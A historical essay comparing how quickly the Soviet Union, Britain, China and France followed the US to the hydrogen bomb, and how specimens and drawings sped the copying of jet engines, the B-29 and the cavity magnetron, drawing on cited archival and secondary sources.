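From 1942 until 1950, Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, favoured a design called the *Classical Super*, in which an atomic bomb would heat one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium and the burning would spread to the other end. Adding deuterium would make the explosion bigger, with no upper limit. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that lighting the fuel would take huge amounts of tritium, and that the burning would probably die out anyway because heat would escape faster than fusion replaced it (Hirsch and Mathews, *The H-Bomb*, 1990).

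The *Sloika*, named after a layered Russian pastry, has alternating shells of uranium and fusion fuel. Ordinary explosives squeeze the shells from outside. The design works, but a much more powerful version would be too big for an aircraft. Teller had thought of a similar design, the Alarm Clock, in 1946, but the Americans never built it.

The *Teller–Ulam design* dates from early 1951 and has two stages. An atomic bomb explodes, and its radiation compresses a separate package of fusion fuel. Compressed fuel burns far better, so the explosion can be almost as large as the designers want. The United States tested the design on 1 November 1952 in a shot codenamed Mike, which yielded more than 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT). *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) points out that the device weighed about 80 tons, so it was an experiment and not a usable weapon.

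### Seven years on the wrong design

The first reports of American work on a hydrogen bomb reached Moscow in 1945, when nobody knew whether one was possible. That October the physicist Marcus Oliphant said publicly in Birmingham that a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those dropped on Japan could now be made. Beria sent an envoy to consult Niels Bohr, who had recently returned from the United States. Bohr said he believed a superbomb made of some new substance was "unreal". German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons designer who later worked from the Russian presidential archive, recounts this in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*. He writes that Bohr's answer did not convince the project's directors but strengthened their view that they should concentrate on the atomic bomb.

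In June 1946 a small group under Zeldovich began studying the Soviet version of the Classical Super, which they called the tube. In March 1948 Fuchs gave his Soviet contact in London a detailed description of the American design, though much of it probably described the design as it stood in 1946. In the igniter, radiation from an atomic bomb was to compress the fuel, an idea that became part of the later working design. The papers contained no proof that the burning would spread through the main cylinder.

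Soviet leaders took the papers as evidence that the Americans were making great progress. In June 1948 they ordered a second group of theorists, under Igor Tamm, to check the calculations of Zeldovich's group. By that autumn Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, had thought of the Sloika. His colleague Vitaly Ginzburg soon proposed fueling it with a solid compound of lithium and deuterium.

Tamm's group was not allowed to read the stolen papers. When Khariton asked in March 1949 for Tamm to see some stolen measurements, officials refused to show the documents to "extra" people. In late April they sent Tamm the measurements without naming the source, twelve days after the *Physical Review* had published similar ones. Fuchs's papers probably helped most by alarming the government into recruiting more theorists, who then came up with a different bomb.

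The Soviet government still did not order a hydrogen bomb until President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would continue its own work. A Soviet committee took up the matter within four days, and on 26 February the government ordered development of both the tube and the Sloika. Truman had announced only an intention, and no American yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. As with Stalin's decree after Hiroshima, fear of what the Americans would have seems to explain the decision at least as well as any new knowledge of what was possible.

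According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, a Sloika was due to be tested in June 1952, but the test was delayed until 12 August 1953, when the bomb yielded about 400 kilotons. Several institutes kept working on the tube until their calculations showed that it was hopeless. The designers decided to drop it in December 1953, and their ministry agreed early in 1954.

On 14 January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov sketched a two-stage bomb, but they planned to squeeze the second stage with hot gas, and the theorists had little faith in it. In March and April the theorists realised that radiation could do the squeezing. Sakharov later called this the Third Idea, the first two being the layers and the solid fuel. They tested it on 22 November 1955 in the RDS-37 bomb, which yielded 1.6 megatons after the designers had halved its power.

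### Nine months or three years

The Soviet Union tested the Sloika nine months and eleven days after Mike, and RDS-37 three years and three weeks after Mike. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, argued in *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) for using the longer lag, because RDS-37 was the first Soviet bomb whose design corresponded to Mike's.

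About 80% of the Sloika's energy came from fission, which is the usual objection to counting it as a hydrogen bomb, but Wellerstein and Geist note that Mike had the same proportion. Mike would also have failed the standard Chinese planners set in 1965, which required a yield of more than a megaton and more than 30% of the energy from fusion. A better reason to exclude the Sloika is that its designers could not scale it up much further. But if the standard is a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, the Soviet Union came first, because the United States had not yet tested one in August 1953.

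The nine-month figure is a poor measure of copying in any case, because Sakharov thought of the Sloika four years before Mike, and it would have exploded before Mike if the project had kept to its schedule. The three-year figure compares similar bombs. Teller and Ulam wrote up their idea in March 1951, and the Americans tested it just under 20 months later. The Soviet theorists had the same idea in March or April 1954, and their colleagues tested it 19 to 21 months later. So nearly all of the lag came from the Soviets having the idea later. The first Soviet atomic bomb was instead held up by a lack of plutonium, which its designers got years after they had the stolen design.

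### What Fuchs's information was worth

American scientists began arguing about this in secret in 1952, before the Mike test. Bethe wrote in May that every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong, so a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information must have failed in the same way. He thought the Americans had found the right design through a series of accidents. One was their use of radiation to transfer energy in a 1951 test, instead of either of two other mechanisms they had considered. He wrote that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Russians had taken a similar course.

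Teller answered that the new design was a fairly small modification of ideas from 1946. Los Alamos had discussed using radiation to compress fuel at a conference that Fuchs attended, and Teller feared that the Soviets might be ahead. He and Bethe were arguing as much about J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, as about Fuchs. Oppenheimer had opposed a crash programme. Teller's account implied that this had wasted an American lead, while Bethe's implied that it had been sensible.

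In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Holloway interprets Goncharov's archival findings as support for Bethe, because Fuchs's information did not provide the basis for a workable bomb. Teller was right that Fuchs had passed on the idea of compression by radiation, although Fuchs later told the FBI that he had not. But Bethe was right that the idea was worth little at the time. Soviet designers set it aside because they thought they could ignite the tube in a simpler way.

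The tube, the useless part of the design, may be the best sign of where the design came from. In an interview transcript held by the Nuclear Museum, the Los Alamos weapons designer J. Carson Mark agreed when Richard Rhodes interviewed him that the tube could have come from spies, because otherwise "who would have had such a damn fool idea?"

It is harder to say how much time the Soviets lost on the tube. Strong theorists worked on it for more than seven years, but the Soviets worked on the Sloika in parallel, and someone had to show that the tube would fail. An *espionage saving* can in principle be negative, and it might have been for the hydrogen bomb, but nobody has estimated it.

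By January 1949 the Soviet project had most of what it needed. Sakharov had suggested in a report that an extra atomic charge could compress the Sloika, and Zeldovich had Fuchs's papers, which described compression by radiation. Nobody in the project put the two ideas together for another five years. Secrecy inside the project may explain the delay, since Sakharov had no formal access to the papers. But Goncharov infers from a research plan of June 1949 that Sakharov had by then heard about the stolen ignition schemes. If so, he missed their significance, as Teller did until 1951.

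### Whether fallout revealed the principle

Hirsch and Mathews proposed another source, the radioactive dust from the Mike test. Fuel that burns under extreme compression leaves unusual traces in the debris. Bethe told them that a competent group could have worked out from those traces that the fuel had been compressed, which he called the "key to the whole business". He also thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to build a bomb using that clue. Before the test, Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had headed the review of the evidence from the first Soviet atomic explosion, had worried that Mike would help the Soviets in this way.

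The Soviet records are strong evidence against the idea. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955), a top-secret laboratory report, describes the first comprehensive Soviet study of such dust, which ran from March to June 1954. The Soviets had collected only a trace of dust from Mike, in March 1953, several months after the explosion.

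The remaining possible source of a clue is the American tests of 1954, which began with the 15-megaton Bravo shot on 1 March. Sampling of their clouds overlapped with the weeks in which the Third Idea appeared, so the dates alone do not rule this out. But Kurchatov and colleagues concluded that the American bombs were thermonuclear and that their debris resembled the Sloika's. The analysts had evidently not learned from the debris that the Americans were using a different principle.

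Fallout may still have helped Britain. Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from the debris of RDS-37, which the Americans had collected and shared with them. His account is second-hand, but Britain was much better placed to learn from fallout than the Soviet Union had been after Mike, because it had an ally to supply samples.

### Where the Third Idea came from

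No document records when Soviet theorists thought of using radiation, and the participants disagreed. In Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, the historian Gennady Gorelik compares three explanations. Goncharov thought that the power of Bravo led the theorists to return to Fuchs's 1948 report. Thomas Reed, an American weapons designer, suspected another spy in 1954. Gorelik thinks that Sakharov had the idea independently and that Zeldovich then recognised it from Fuchs's papers.

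Each account has a weak point. Gorelik found no evidence that anyone in the Soviet project in 1954 had noticed how much larger Bravo was than the Sloika. Reed has no document to support his claim of a second spy, though one participant, Lev Feoktistov, thought the idea came too suddenly to be home-grown and that a few words from a well-placed source would have been enough. Gorelik's own account rests on his reading of Sakharov's memoirs, in which Sakharov wrote that several people apparently had the idea at once.

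Wellerstein and Geist think the Sloika led to the Third Idea. The Sloika's main weakness was that ordinary explosives could not compress it enough, so its designers had good reason to look for something stronger, such as an atomic bomb. The sketch of January 1954 shows what looks like a Sloika where the second stage would be, and the memo's title refers to using a bomb to compress a Sloika. They also argue against the theory of a second spy, noting that Soviet scientists were still unsure whether American bombs worked the same way even after they had their own two-stage design. Russia's security services also had a motive to claim the credit, because that would have discredited Sakharov, who had become a famous dissident.

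This is the best-supported explanation for the idea of using two stages. It explains the switch from gas to radiation less well, since the sketch did not include radiation. The Sloika also held the project back for a time. After its successful test, the government took Sakharov's advice and ordered a larger version, which Goncharov says sidetracked the theorists. But the Soviets had already set up production of solid lithium fuel for the Sloika, so they could use the fuel as soon as they had the Third Idea. This probably helps explain why they went from idea to test as fast as the Americans.

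### Britain, China and France

Britain began its programme in 1954 and had its first clear success in November 1957. It is doubtful whether its tests in May of that year succeeded. Billaud and Journé's history of the French bomb dates British success to 15 May, but the London Review of Books' *Britain's thermonuclear bluff* argues that Orange Herald, one of the devices tested that May, was very probably just a large atomic bomb.

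China started work on the hydrogen bomb earlier than its test dates suggest. According to *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024), a theory group began in December 1960, almost four years before the first Chinese atomic test, and grew to nearly 40 people. In 1963 another group began studying the Soviet Sloika design. The Soviet Union had promised China a sample bomb of this type in 1957 but cancelled the arrangement in 1959. Nobody knows how the Chinese obtained the design, and some of its data was missing. The group spent about a year on it before concluding that it could not lead to a hydrogen bomb.

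Theorists then searched public sources for clues. They got permission to borrow every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945, but found only a sentence about "Edward Teller's brilliant idea that led to the creation of hydrogen bomb". Photographs were more useful. Zhou Guangzhao, one of the theorists, noticed that pictures of nuclear missiles often showed a long cylinder, while the Sloika was a large ball, and he concluded that a hydrogen bomb must work on a different principle.

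China began its serious push for a hydrogen bomb after its atomic test of October 1964. Mao complained that three more years was too slow, and in February 1965 the government set a target of 1968. The theorists first went back to the Sloika and to a scheme similar to the Classical Super, but calculations ruled out both. They found the principle during what became known as the "100 days in Shanghai", tested it on 28 December 1966, and exploded a full-power bomb on 17 June 1967.

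French scientists knew more than any of the other copiers about the hydrogen bombs that already existed, but for years they made the least use of that knowledge. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, by Pierre Billaud, who directed the weapons laboratory at Limeil, and Venance Journé (2008), says that by 1965 Billaud's colleagues knew that hydrogen bombs existed, which fuel they used, and roughly how large, heavy and powerful the American ones in Europe were. They also had American computers far better than any Teller had in the 1940s. But they did not think of separating the bomb into two stages.

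The main reason for the delay was lack of money and interest. France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, but the defence ministry refused to fund hydrogen bomb research, and the authorities did not support it until 1966. When a minister suggested 1970 as a possible test date, President de Gaulle remarked that such things took a lot of time. Billaud arranged meetings with outside scientists, who listened politely but contributed little. In 1965 the head of the fusion branch demanded all the laboratory's computing power for a new program, while Billaud thought they lacked a concept. Billaud replaced him. The new team worked out that the fuel had to be much denser, but did not know how to achieve this.

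The French worked out how to build a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and tested one on 24 August 1968. *Brainpower matters* (2019), a blog post about Billaud and Journé's article, credits Michel Carayol with the French discovery and asks whether France needed British help. Billaud and Journé say that "a timely tip from a foreign source" hastened the success, and the source was reportedly British. If the French already had Carayol's idea, they may have mainly learned from the tip which of their own ideas to trust.

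| | Serious commitment | First two-stage test | Interval | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 1950 | November 1952 | 2 years 9 months | None known |
| Soviet Union | February 1950 | November 1955 | 5 years 9 months | Fuchs's papers; news of American tests |
| Britain | 1954 | November 1957 | 3 to 4 years | Soviet fallout, according to Bethe |
| China | February 1965 | December 1966 | 1 year 11 months | Soviet Sloika design; press photographs |
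| France | 1966 | August 1968 | About 2 years | Tip from abroad, reportedly British |

### Knowing that it works, without the recipe

News of the Mike test reached the press on 7 November 1952, six days after the explosion (Wellerstein, 2012, *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*). From then on, any government could know that a very large fusion explosion was possible. The four countries that followed tested their first two-stage bombs between three and almost sixteen years after Mike. Most of that spread comes from differences in when they committed to building one. Once committed, Britain, China and France took roughly two to four years. The United States had taken less than three, without an earlier test to show it was possible.

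This is weak evidence that knowing a hydrogen bomb could work made the search for a design much faster. The dates when each government committed to a bomb are rough, and China and France had done years of preliminary work. They also started later, when more of the physics had been published. The Soviet interval looks long partly because the government committed almost three years before the American Mike test, while its theorists were still pursuing the tube.

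A rival can also draw the wrong lesson from a demonstration. A month after Mike, Beria told Kurchatov that the Americans had apparently tested something of the Sloika type, and that everyone should work harder on the Sloika. Bravo may have been more informative. Goncharov writes that it convinced the theorists that an effective method existed. Since they had already abandoned the tube and had little hope for a bigger Sloika, only a two-stage design was left. They had sketched one six weeks before Bravo but doubted it, so the test could have given them a reason to persist, though not the original idea.

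Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible probably helped rivals most by encouraging them to persist. Bethe thought that the American calculations of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to give up on the hydrogen bomb. Chinese theorists got equally discouraging results in 1965 but looked for another design because they knew that a working one existed.

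## Jet engines and radar: copying with a specimen in hand

The countries that followed the United States to the hydrogen bomb had news reports, photographs and, in the Soviet case, a faulty description, but no American bomb to take apart. Rivals and allies were sometimes able to buy, capture or receive as a gift an actual jet engine, bomber or radar set. Making a working copy then took them between about two months, for a radar valve, and about two years, for a heavy bomber.

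### What a specimen shows and what it hides

*Reverse engineering* means working out how a thing is made by studying a specimen. An engineer who takes a jet engine apart can measure every part, see how the parts fit together, and send metal samples to a chemist to identify their elements. Running the engine first lets the engineer measure its thrust, temperatures and fuel use. The specimen also shows the copying firm that the layout can work.

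A specimen does not show everything a factory needs to know to copy it. Suppose a shaft in the specimen measures 50.02 millimetres. The maker might accept anything from 50.00 to 50.04, or only from 50.01 to 50.03, and the measurement fits both. Twenty specimens would show a spread of sizes but not which shafts the inspectors rejected. Chemical analysis can identify the elements in an alloy, but the alloy's strength at high temperature also depends on how the maker melted, forged and heat-treated it. The copier also cannot tell which features are essential and which the designer chose for convenience.

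Good drawings give the tolerances, and people who worked on the original can explain its design choices. The jet engine and radar cases differ in how much of this help came with the hardware.

### Two inventors and a late American start

A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it, and expels the hot gas backwards as a jet. On its way out, the gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, had the idea in late 1929 and applied for a patent in 1930 (Young 2002, *Lighting the Flame*). The Air Ministry refused to pay for the work, but private backers had raised about $30,000 by March 1937. Whittle first ran an engine on 12 April that year.

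Hans von Ohain, a German physicist, had the idea much later than Whittle but ran his first engine about a month before him. The aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel funded his work, and a Heinkel aircraft made the first jet flight on 27 August 1939. Whittle's engine first flew almost 21 months later, on 15 May 1941, because he had far less money. Neither man knew of the other's work, so there was no copying lag between them.

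American engineers had the idea too. In 1923 a government physicist, Edward Buckingham, had reported that jet propulsion would never be practical, even for military purposes. He assumed speeds of about 250 miles an hour and heavy industrial compressors. The national aeronautics laboratory accepted his conclusion, which discouraged serious research for more than a decade, much as the wrong measurement of graphite misled German reactor scientists. Some engineers remained interested. In August 1939 Ezra Kotcher, an instructor at the Air Corps Engineering School, recommended research on gas turbines for high-speed flight, but General Henry Arnold's staff apparently ignored his report. Arnold, who commanded the Air Corps, wanted aircraft that factories could deliver within two years at most.

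In April 1941 Arnold watched Whittle's engine push an aircraft along a British runway. He had known of the British work since September 1940, and in February 1941 had asked for a committee on jet propulsion, partly because of intelligence reports about Germany. The committee began with rockets for take-off, turbines driving propellers and fans driven by piston engines. After the demonstration Arnold stopped waiting for the committee and set about getting Whittle's design, reasoning that if the British had come this far, the Germans must have too. Like Stalin after Hiroshima, he both feared a rival and knew that the technology worked, but the demonstration also showed him which of several approaches to pursue.

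### The Whittle engine at General Electric

On 4 September 1941, Arnold's office offered General Electric the job of reproducing the W.2B, a Whittle design meant to give 1,650 pounds of thrust. *Power Jets a brief resumé*, a timeline of Whittle's company, dates the handover to 1 October, when an older engine, the W.1X, was flown to America with some of the company's staff. General Electric therefore had a running W.1X and reportedly incomplete drawings of the W.2B.

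The American version of the engine, the I-A, stalled in its first test on 18 March 1942 and ran on 18 April. That was six and a half months after the specimen arrived and five years after Whittle's first run, so almost all of the copying lag came before the Americans had the engine or wanted it.

General Electric was unusually well placed to use what it received because it made turbosuperchargers, which use a turbine in a piston engine's exhaust to compress the intake air. It therefore already had people who understood fast compressors and very hot turbine wheels. According to GE Aerospace, the company's engineers gave Whittle's design a stronger compressor wheel, an automatic control system and better alloys for the turbine blades, among other changes. Brigadier General Benjamin Chidlaw, who ran the programme, thought General Electric's experience with alloys was the main reason the American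 jet aircraft was ahead of the British Meteor fighter in mid-1942.

The copied engine, the I-A, ran, but by August 1942 the engineers knew that it would never give more than 1,250 pounds of thrust, three quarters of what Arnold had ordered. They had also been comparing it with the wrong standard, because the British had used different thrust curves. General Electric did not discover this until early 1943, more than a year after it had received the drawings, though an engineer from Whittle's firm could have quickly explained the difference if anyone had known to ask.

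Whittle visited in June 1942 and found cracked turbine blades, failing bearings, excessive temperatures and carbon building up in the combustion chambers. GE's *History in the Making* credits him with helping the workers find the flaw that kept burning out the bearings. He also warned that the engines on the new aircraft, the Bell XP-59A, were too close to the fuselage for air to flow into them properly. Bell's designers had begun with little more than a freehand sketch of the engine, and Arnold's secrecy rules kept them out of the national laboratory's wind tunnels. The XP-59A made its official first flight on 2 October 1942, a year after the W.1X arrived, but the type never saw combat. According to NASA, the redesigned engine that followed the I-A also fell short in tests in the summer of 1943.

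Comparison with Westinghouse gives a rough estimate of how much time the specimen saved. Westinghouse, one of the turbine makers on Arnold's committee, designed and built its own turbojet without having Whittle's to copy. The US Navy asked for the engine around December 1941, and it ran in March 1943, about 15 months later. General Electric, which had Whittle's engine, had needed seven and a half months from its contract. By this comparison, British help saved seven or eight months once funding was in place. The true saving could well have been smaller, because the two engines differed in type and size and Westinghouse lacked General Electric's years of work on turbosuperchargers.

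Germany built more jet engines than Britain or the United States, without copying anyone. IMechE's *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*, a review of research by Hermione Giffard, gives 745 engines built by two British makers by 1945 and 296 by three American ones. BMW and Junkers together built about nine times the British number. Anyone who captured a German engine got a sound layout but a poor turbine, because Germany was short of the ingredients for heat-resistant alloys. The main Junkers engine was designed to last 25 to 35 hours but seldom lasted more than ten in use.

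### The Nene in Moscow

The Soviet Union captured German jet engines in 1945 and put versions of them into its first jet fighters, so by 1946 it knew turbojets worked but wanted better ones. Rolls-Royce's Nene gave much more thrust than the German engines and lasted far longer. Britain was deep in debt and looking for exports, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The Comet Affair* quotes the Air Ministry's assurance that Rolls-Royce was confident of staying "several steps ahead" of any customer. The engine was no longer secret, and a junior minister told Parliament in 1948 that it had gone onto the "Open" list in the normal way (Hansard, 1948).

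The aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan and the engine designer Vladimir Klimov led the Soviet delegation that visited Rolls-Royce in 1946. Their hosts chose what to show them, including clean workshops, drawings and the machining of the compressor. In a favourite factory story, Klimov dropped handkerchiefs on the floor to pick up metal shavings, but Sukhanovsky (2012) dismisses this as a tall tale in *Klimov*, a Russian biography published with the engine company's approval. The delegation had wanted three engines and a licence to make more. According to Hansard (1949), the final sale was 25 Nene engines and 30 smaller Derwents.

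The first Nene engines reached Factory 45 in Moscow by the end of 1946. Designers from several plants took them apart, measured them and finished a set of drawings in about two months. They used up six engines on measurement, materials analysis and long test runs, which would have been impossible with a single specimen. Klimov's bureau had already sketched an engine of this type from photographs, and revised the design using the real engine. Most of its staff were piston-engine specialists, so the bureau ran courses on turbines, compressors and gas flow.

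Sources disagree about whether drawings came with the engines. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* page says that the Soviet Union also received technical documentation, while Sukhanovsky says that it got none. Sukhanovsky's version fits better with the two months of measuring, because engineers with the manufacturing drawings would have had little need to measure. They may still have had operating manuals.

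When his engineers asked to improve the copy, Klimov told them to change nothing until they had gained experience. They could not obey him completely, because the Nene was designed in inches and Soviet factories worked in millimetres. Converting the lengths was easy, but setting new clearances and tight fits for fast-spinning parts was hard, because the specimen showed only Rolls-Royce's final sizes. The engine underperformed if a fit was too loose, and parts failed if it was too tight. Slots cut slightly too wide for the turbine blades made the engine whine unpleasantly. The exhaust nozzle burned through until someone shortened it slightly.

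The blades themselves gave the most trouble. They turn at high speed in gas at roughly a thousand degrees, so the metal must resist both heat and creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. Soviet metallurgists working on the Derwent found an alloy that could stand the heat as well as the British one did, but it still crept. The test pilot Stepan Mikoyan, the designer's nephew, recalled workers at the Moscow factory telling him that Rolls-Royce kept its alloy and blade shops secret, while the Soviet plant guarded its assembly shop. If that is right, Rolls-Royce was protecting the part of its knowledge that a buyer could not get by dismantling the product. (China's much later trouble with fighter engines, which comes up again with stealth aircraft, had a good deal to do with the same hot parts.)

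By the end of 1947 the Soviet Union had copied the Nene as the RD-45 and the Derwent as the RD-500. The Nene had first run in October 1944, so the copying lag was about three years, of which at most one year came after delivery. The MiG-15 fighter first flew on 30 December 1947 with an imported Nene, and Sukhanovsky dates its mass production with the RD-45 to March 1948. According to Flight International, a British minister told Parliament in 1953 that the Soviets were making an almost exact copy in quantity by October 1949. The Russian dates are probably nearer the truth, because British officials were judging from outside and also dated the MiG-15 prototype to July 1948, at least six months after it flew.

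Klimov then let his engineers improve the design. The VK-1 passed its state tests in early 1949 with almost 20% more thrust than the RD-45. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Russian VK-1 Jet* page describes it as essentially an improved Nene with larger combustion chambers, turbine blades and tailpipe. By one account in Sukhanovsky, Klimov allowed more air through the engine but strictly forbade a higher temperature, a sensible rule because he did not know how much more heat the hot parts could take. Stepan Mikoyan instead remembered that better blade metal allowed hotter gas. The government approved production in May 1949 with a service life of 100 hours, and the makers guaranteed 250 by 1952, so making the engine durable took several years longer than getting it to run.

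### What the sale was worth

British politicians argued for years about how much time the engines had saved the Soviet Union, with estimates ranging from none to twelve years.

| Who said it | When | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Supply experts, as a Labour MP reported | 1951 | None; the Russians could learn nothing new |
| Duncan Sandys, Conservative Minister of Supply | 1953 | About 2 years |
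| Air Commodore Harvey, MP | 1950 | 10 to 12 years |

The lowest figure comes from Hansard (1951), where the MP was defending the Labour government that had approved the sale. In Hansard (1953), another speaker cited evidence from the aircraft industry that no technical secrets had been lost. That may have been true in a narrow sense, since the Nene was on the open list and Rolls-Royce had kept its alloy methods to itself. But it is hard to reconcile with the RD-45, because Soviet designers obviously learned from the engines how to build a better turbojet than any they had.

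According to Sukhanovsky, Harvey's figure counts the years Britain had spent on research. The Soviet Union would not have needed to repeat them all, since it had the German engines and its designer Arkhip Lyulka was working on one of his own. Sandys's estimate, also in Hansard (1953), is the most plausible of the three. He had a political reason to make the sale look bad, yet he put the gain at only about two years. His ministry put the whole British lead in 1946 at about five years, so by these estimates the sale of dozens of engines removed less than half of it. Neither he nor his ministry gave a calculation.

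### A bomber copied part by part

The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber is a larger case of the same kind. The United States had refused Soviet requests for such bombers, but three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and the Soviet government kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to copy the aircraft. The result, the Tu-4, first flew 23 months later, in May 1947. The B-29 had first flown in September 1942, so the copying lag was four years and eight months. Squadrons began to receive the Tu-4 in large numbers in 1949.

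Tupolev's staff took one aircraft apart and drew its roughly 100,000 parts. The inch problem came up again in the aluminium skin, because Soviet mills rolled sheet in metric thicknesses. The designers had to choose between slightly thinner sheet, which might be too weak, and slightly thicker sheet, which added weight. They made this choice place by place across the airframe, and the finished bomber was only about 1% heavier than the original.

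The Tu-4 used Soviet guns and a Soviet engine rather than copies of the American ones. The engine came from a line that began with an American design licensed in the 1930s, and without it, copying the bomber would probably have taken much longer. Most of the remaining work fell on the hundreds of suppliers, which had to learn to make instruments, tyres, plastics and electrical equipment to a standard they had not met before. They could learn from a specimen what a part should do, but each still had to work out how to make it, a smaller version of the problem with turbine blades.

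### Early-warning radar

Radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes from distant objects. Heinrich Hertz found in the 1880s that solid objects reflect radio waves, and in 1904 another German, Christian Hülsmeyer, demonstrated a device for preventing ship collisions, but few people were interested. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017) describes how Britain and Germany both developed radar in secret in the 1930s, each learning little about the other's work.

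Germany had better radar sets than Britain. By 1938 it had the Freya, which used a much shorter wavelength than the British Chain Home stations and located aircraft more accurately. But the British knew they wanted radar to defend against bombers, because German aircraft had bombed London in the First World War. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding linked the stations to control rooms that could send fighters to meet a raid, so his pilots did not have to patrol all day. German units also passed radar warnings to their fighters, but each unit relied on its own sets, and no central command combined the reports.

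Germany had evidence of the British network before the war. Chain Home's tall masts were visible along the coast, and in the summer of 1939 a Zeppelin flew past to listen for signals. Its receivers were tuned mainly to short wavelengths like those of German radar and missed the longer British one. Brow also reports that the Germans did detect transmissions at 12 metres, but General Wolfgang Martini, the head of air force signals, could not believe that anyone would use such a long wavelength for radar. In July 1940 the head of German air force intelligence wrote a survey of British air defences that did not mention radar at all. Much like Beria, who took the American Mike test for a bomb like his own, the Germans had seen a sign of the technology and interpreted it by what they had built themselves.

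The British made a similar mistake. In 1939 a German scientist sent them a letter, later called the Oslo Report, that described German radar among other secrets. The service ministries thought it was disinformation, and they did not fully accept that Germany had radar until 1941, when British scientists intercepted signals from German sets.

Brow puts the British advantage at about nine months in 1940, after which Germany also turned its radar into an effective air defence system. This figure should be treated with caution, because Brow equates it with the Battle of Britain, which the British usually date from July to October, less than four months. It also measures how long Britain's defences were better organised rather than how long copying took, since Germany already had the hardware. A German team with a complete Chain Home set would have found little worth copying, and would have learned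 nothing about the telephone lines and control rooms that made it useful.

### The cavity magnetron

Short waves allow a radar to be small enough for an aircraft and to pick out small objects, but in the 1930s nobody had a practical source of strong radio waves about ten centimetres long. The cavity magnetron, a copper block with a ring of holes around a central space, provided one. A magnet makes electrons circle in the central space, and as they pass the openings they set up oscillations in the holes, much as blowing across the top of a bottle makes the air inside vibrate. The size and shape of the holes largely set the wavelength.

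John Randall and Harry Boot ran the first British cavity magnetron at the University of Birmingham on 21 February 1940. It produced about 400 watts. Within months, engineers at the General Electric Company in Wembley (a British firm unrelated to the American one) had turned it into a sealed tube that produced many times more power. In September a British mission led by the scientist Henry Tizard, which included the radar scientist Edward Bowen, took a magnetron and drawings to the United States.

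Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories tested the magnetron on 6 October and started making copies. An X-ray of the specimen then showed eight holes, while the drawings showed six. Bowen telephoned Wembley and learned that the makers had tried different numbers of holes within a small batch, and that he had been given the one with eight. Bell copied the specimen and had working magnetrons by the end of the year. In early January 1941, a new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used one to get radar echoes from buildings across the river. American warships had production radars of this type from the spring of 1942.

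Germany got its specimen on the night of 2 February 1943, when a British bomber carrying a ground-mapping radar crashed near Rotterdam. British commanders had argued over whether to risk the magnetron over enemy territory, because its solid copper block was very hard to destroy. German engineers rebuilt the set and had working copies of the magnetron before the end of the year. They also produced a receiver that night fighters were using by the autumn to home in on the British radar. A German night-fighter radar with a magnetron reached squadrons in early 1945, about two years after the crash, and only in small numbers.

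The design had never really been a British secret. Hans Hollmann, a German engineer, had applied for a patent on a magnetron with several cavities in 1935. Nikolai Alekseev and Dmitri Malyarov built one in Leningrad in 1936 and 1937 and published it in a Soviet journal in 1940. A Japanese company had a ten-centimetre tube giving about 500 watts in 1939. Brow quotes the judgement that the military authorities' lack of interest held back German work on magnetrons. So Germany already had the basic design in its patent files, and the wreck near Rotterdam showed that an enemy thought it worth putting in bombers. The wreck also supplied a finished tube to copy, so we can't tell how much effect that evidence would have had alone.

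### Months from specimen to copy

The table counts months from the arrival of the specimen, except for the B-29, where it counts from Stalin's order.

| Transfer | Specimen | Drawings | People | Months to a working copy | Months to production or service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whittle engine to the US, 1941 | One engine | Yes, incomplete | Staff, then Whittle | 6½ | 10, to first engines fit for flight; never mass-produced in this form |
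| Nene to the Soviet Union, 1946 | 25 engines in all | Disputed | A factory visit | 12 or fewer | About 15, or 34 by the British date |
| B-29 to the Soviet Union, 1944 | Three aircraft | No | No | 23 | About 4 years, to large-scale service |
| Magnetron to the US, 1940 | One tube | Yes | Bowen; Wembley by telephone | 2 to 3 | About 19 |
| Magnetron to Germany, 1943 | A damaged radar set | No | No | Under 11 | About 24, in small numbers |

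Allies with drawings and people got a working copy sooner than rivals without them, but other differences may also have contributed. A magnetron is far simpler than a bomber, General Electric had made turbosuperchargers for years, and German factories were under heavy bombing in 1943 and 1944. The two magnetron rows are the most useful pair because they compare the same device, but even there the United States had a new laboratory devoted to the subject, while German commanders had shown little interest in it.

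The last two columns are more consistent. In every row, production or service took longer than the first working copy, and in the magnetron rows it took at least twice as long. The delay came from things a specimen does not contain, such as durable alloys, tolerances a factory can hold, and suppliers able to meet them.

We cannot separate the value of people from the value of drawings in these cases, because the two American transfers included both and the B-29 and Rotterdam transfers included neither. Only a few details hint at what each contributed. A telephone call explained two extra holes, a visit fixed a bearing problem, and nobody thought to ask about a set of thrust curves for more than a year.

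## Stealth aircraft: a long lag despite public knowledge and spying

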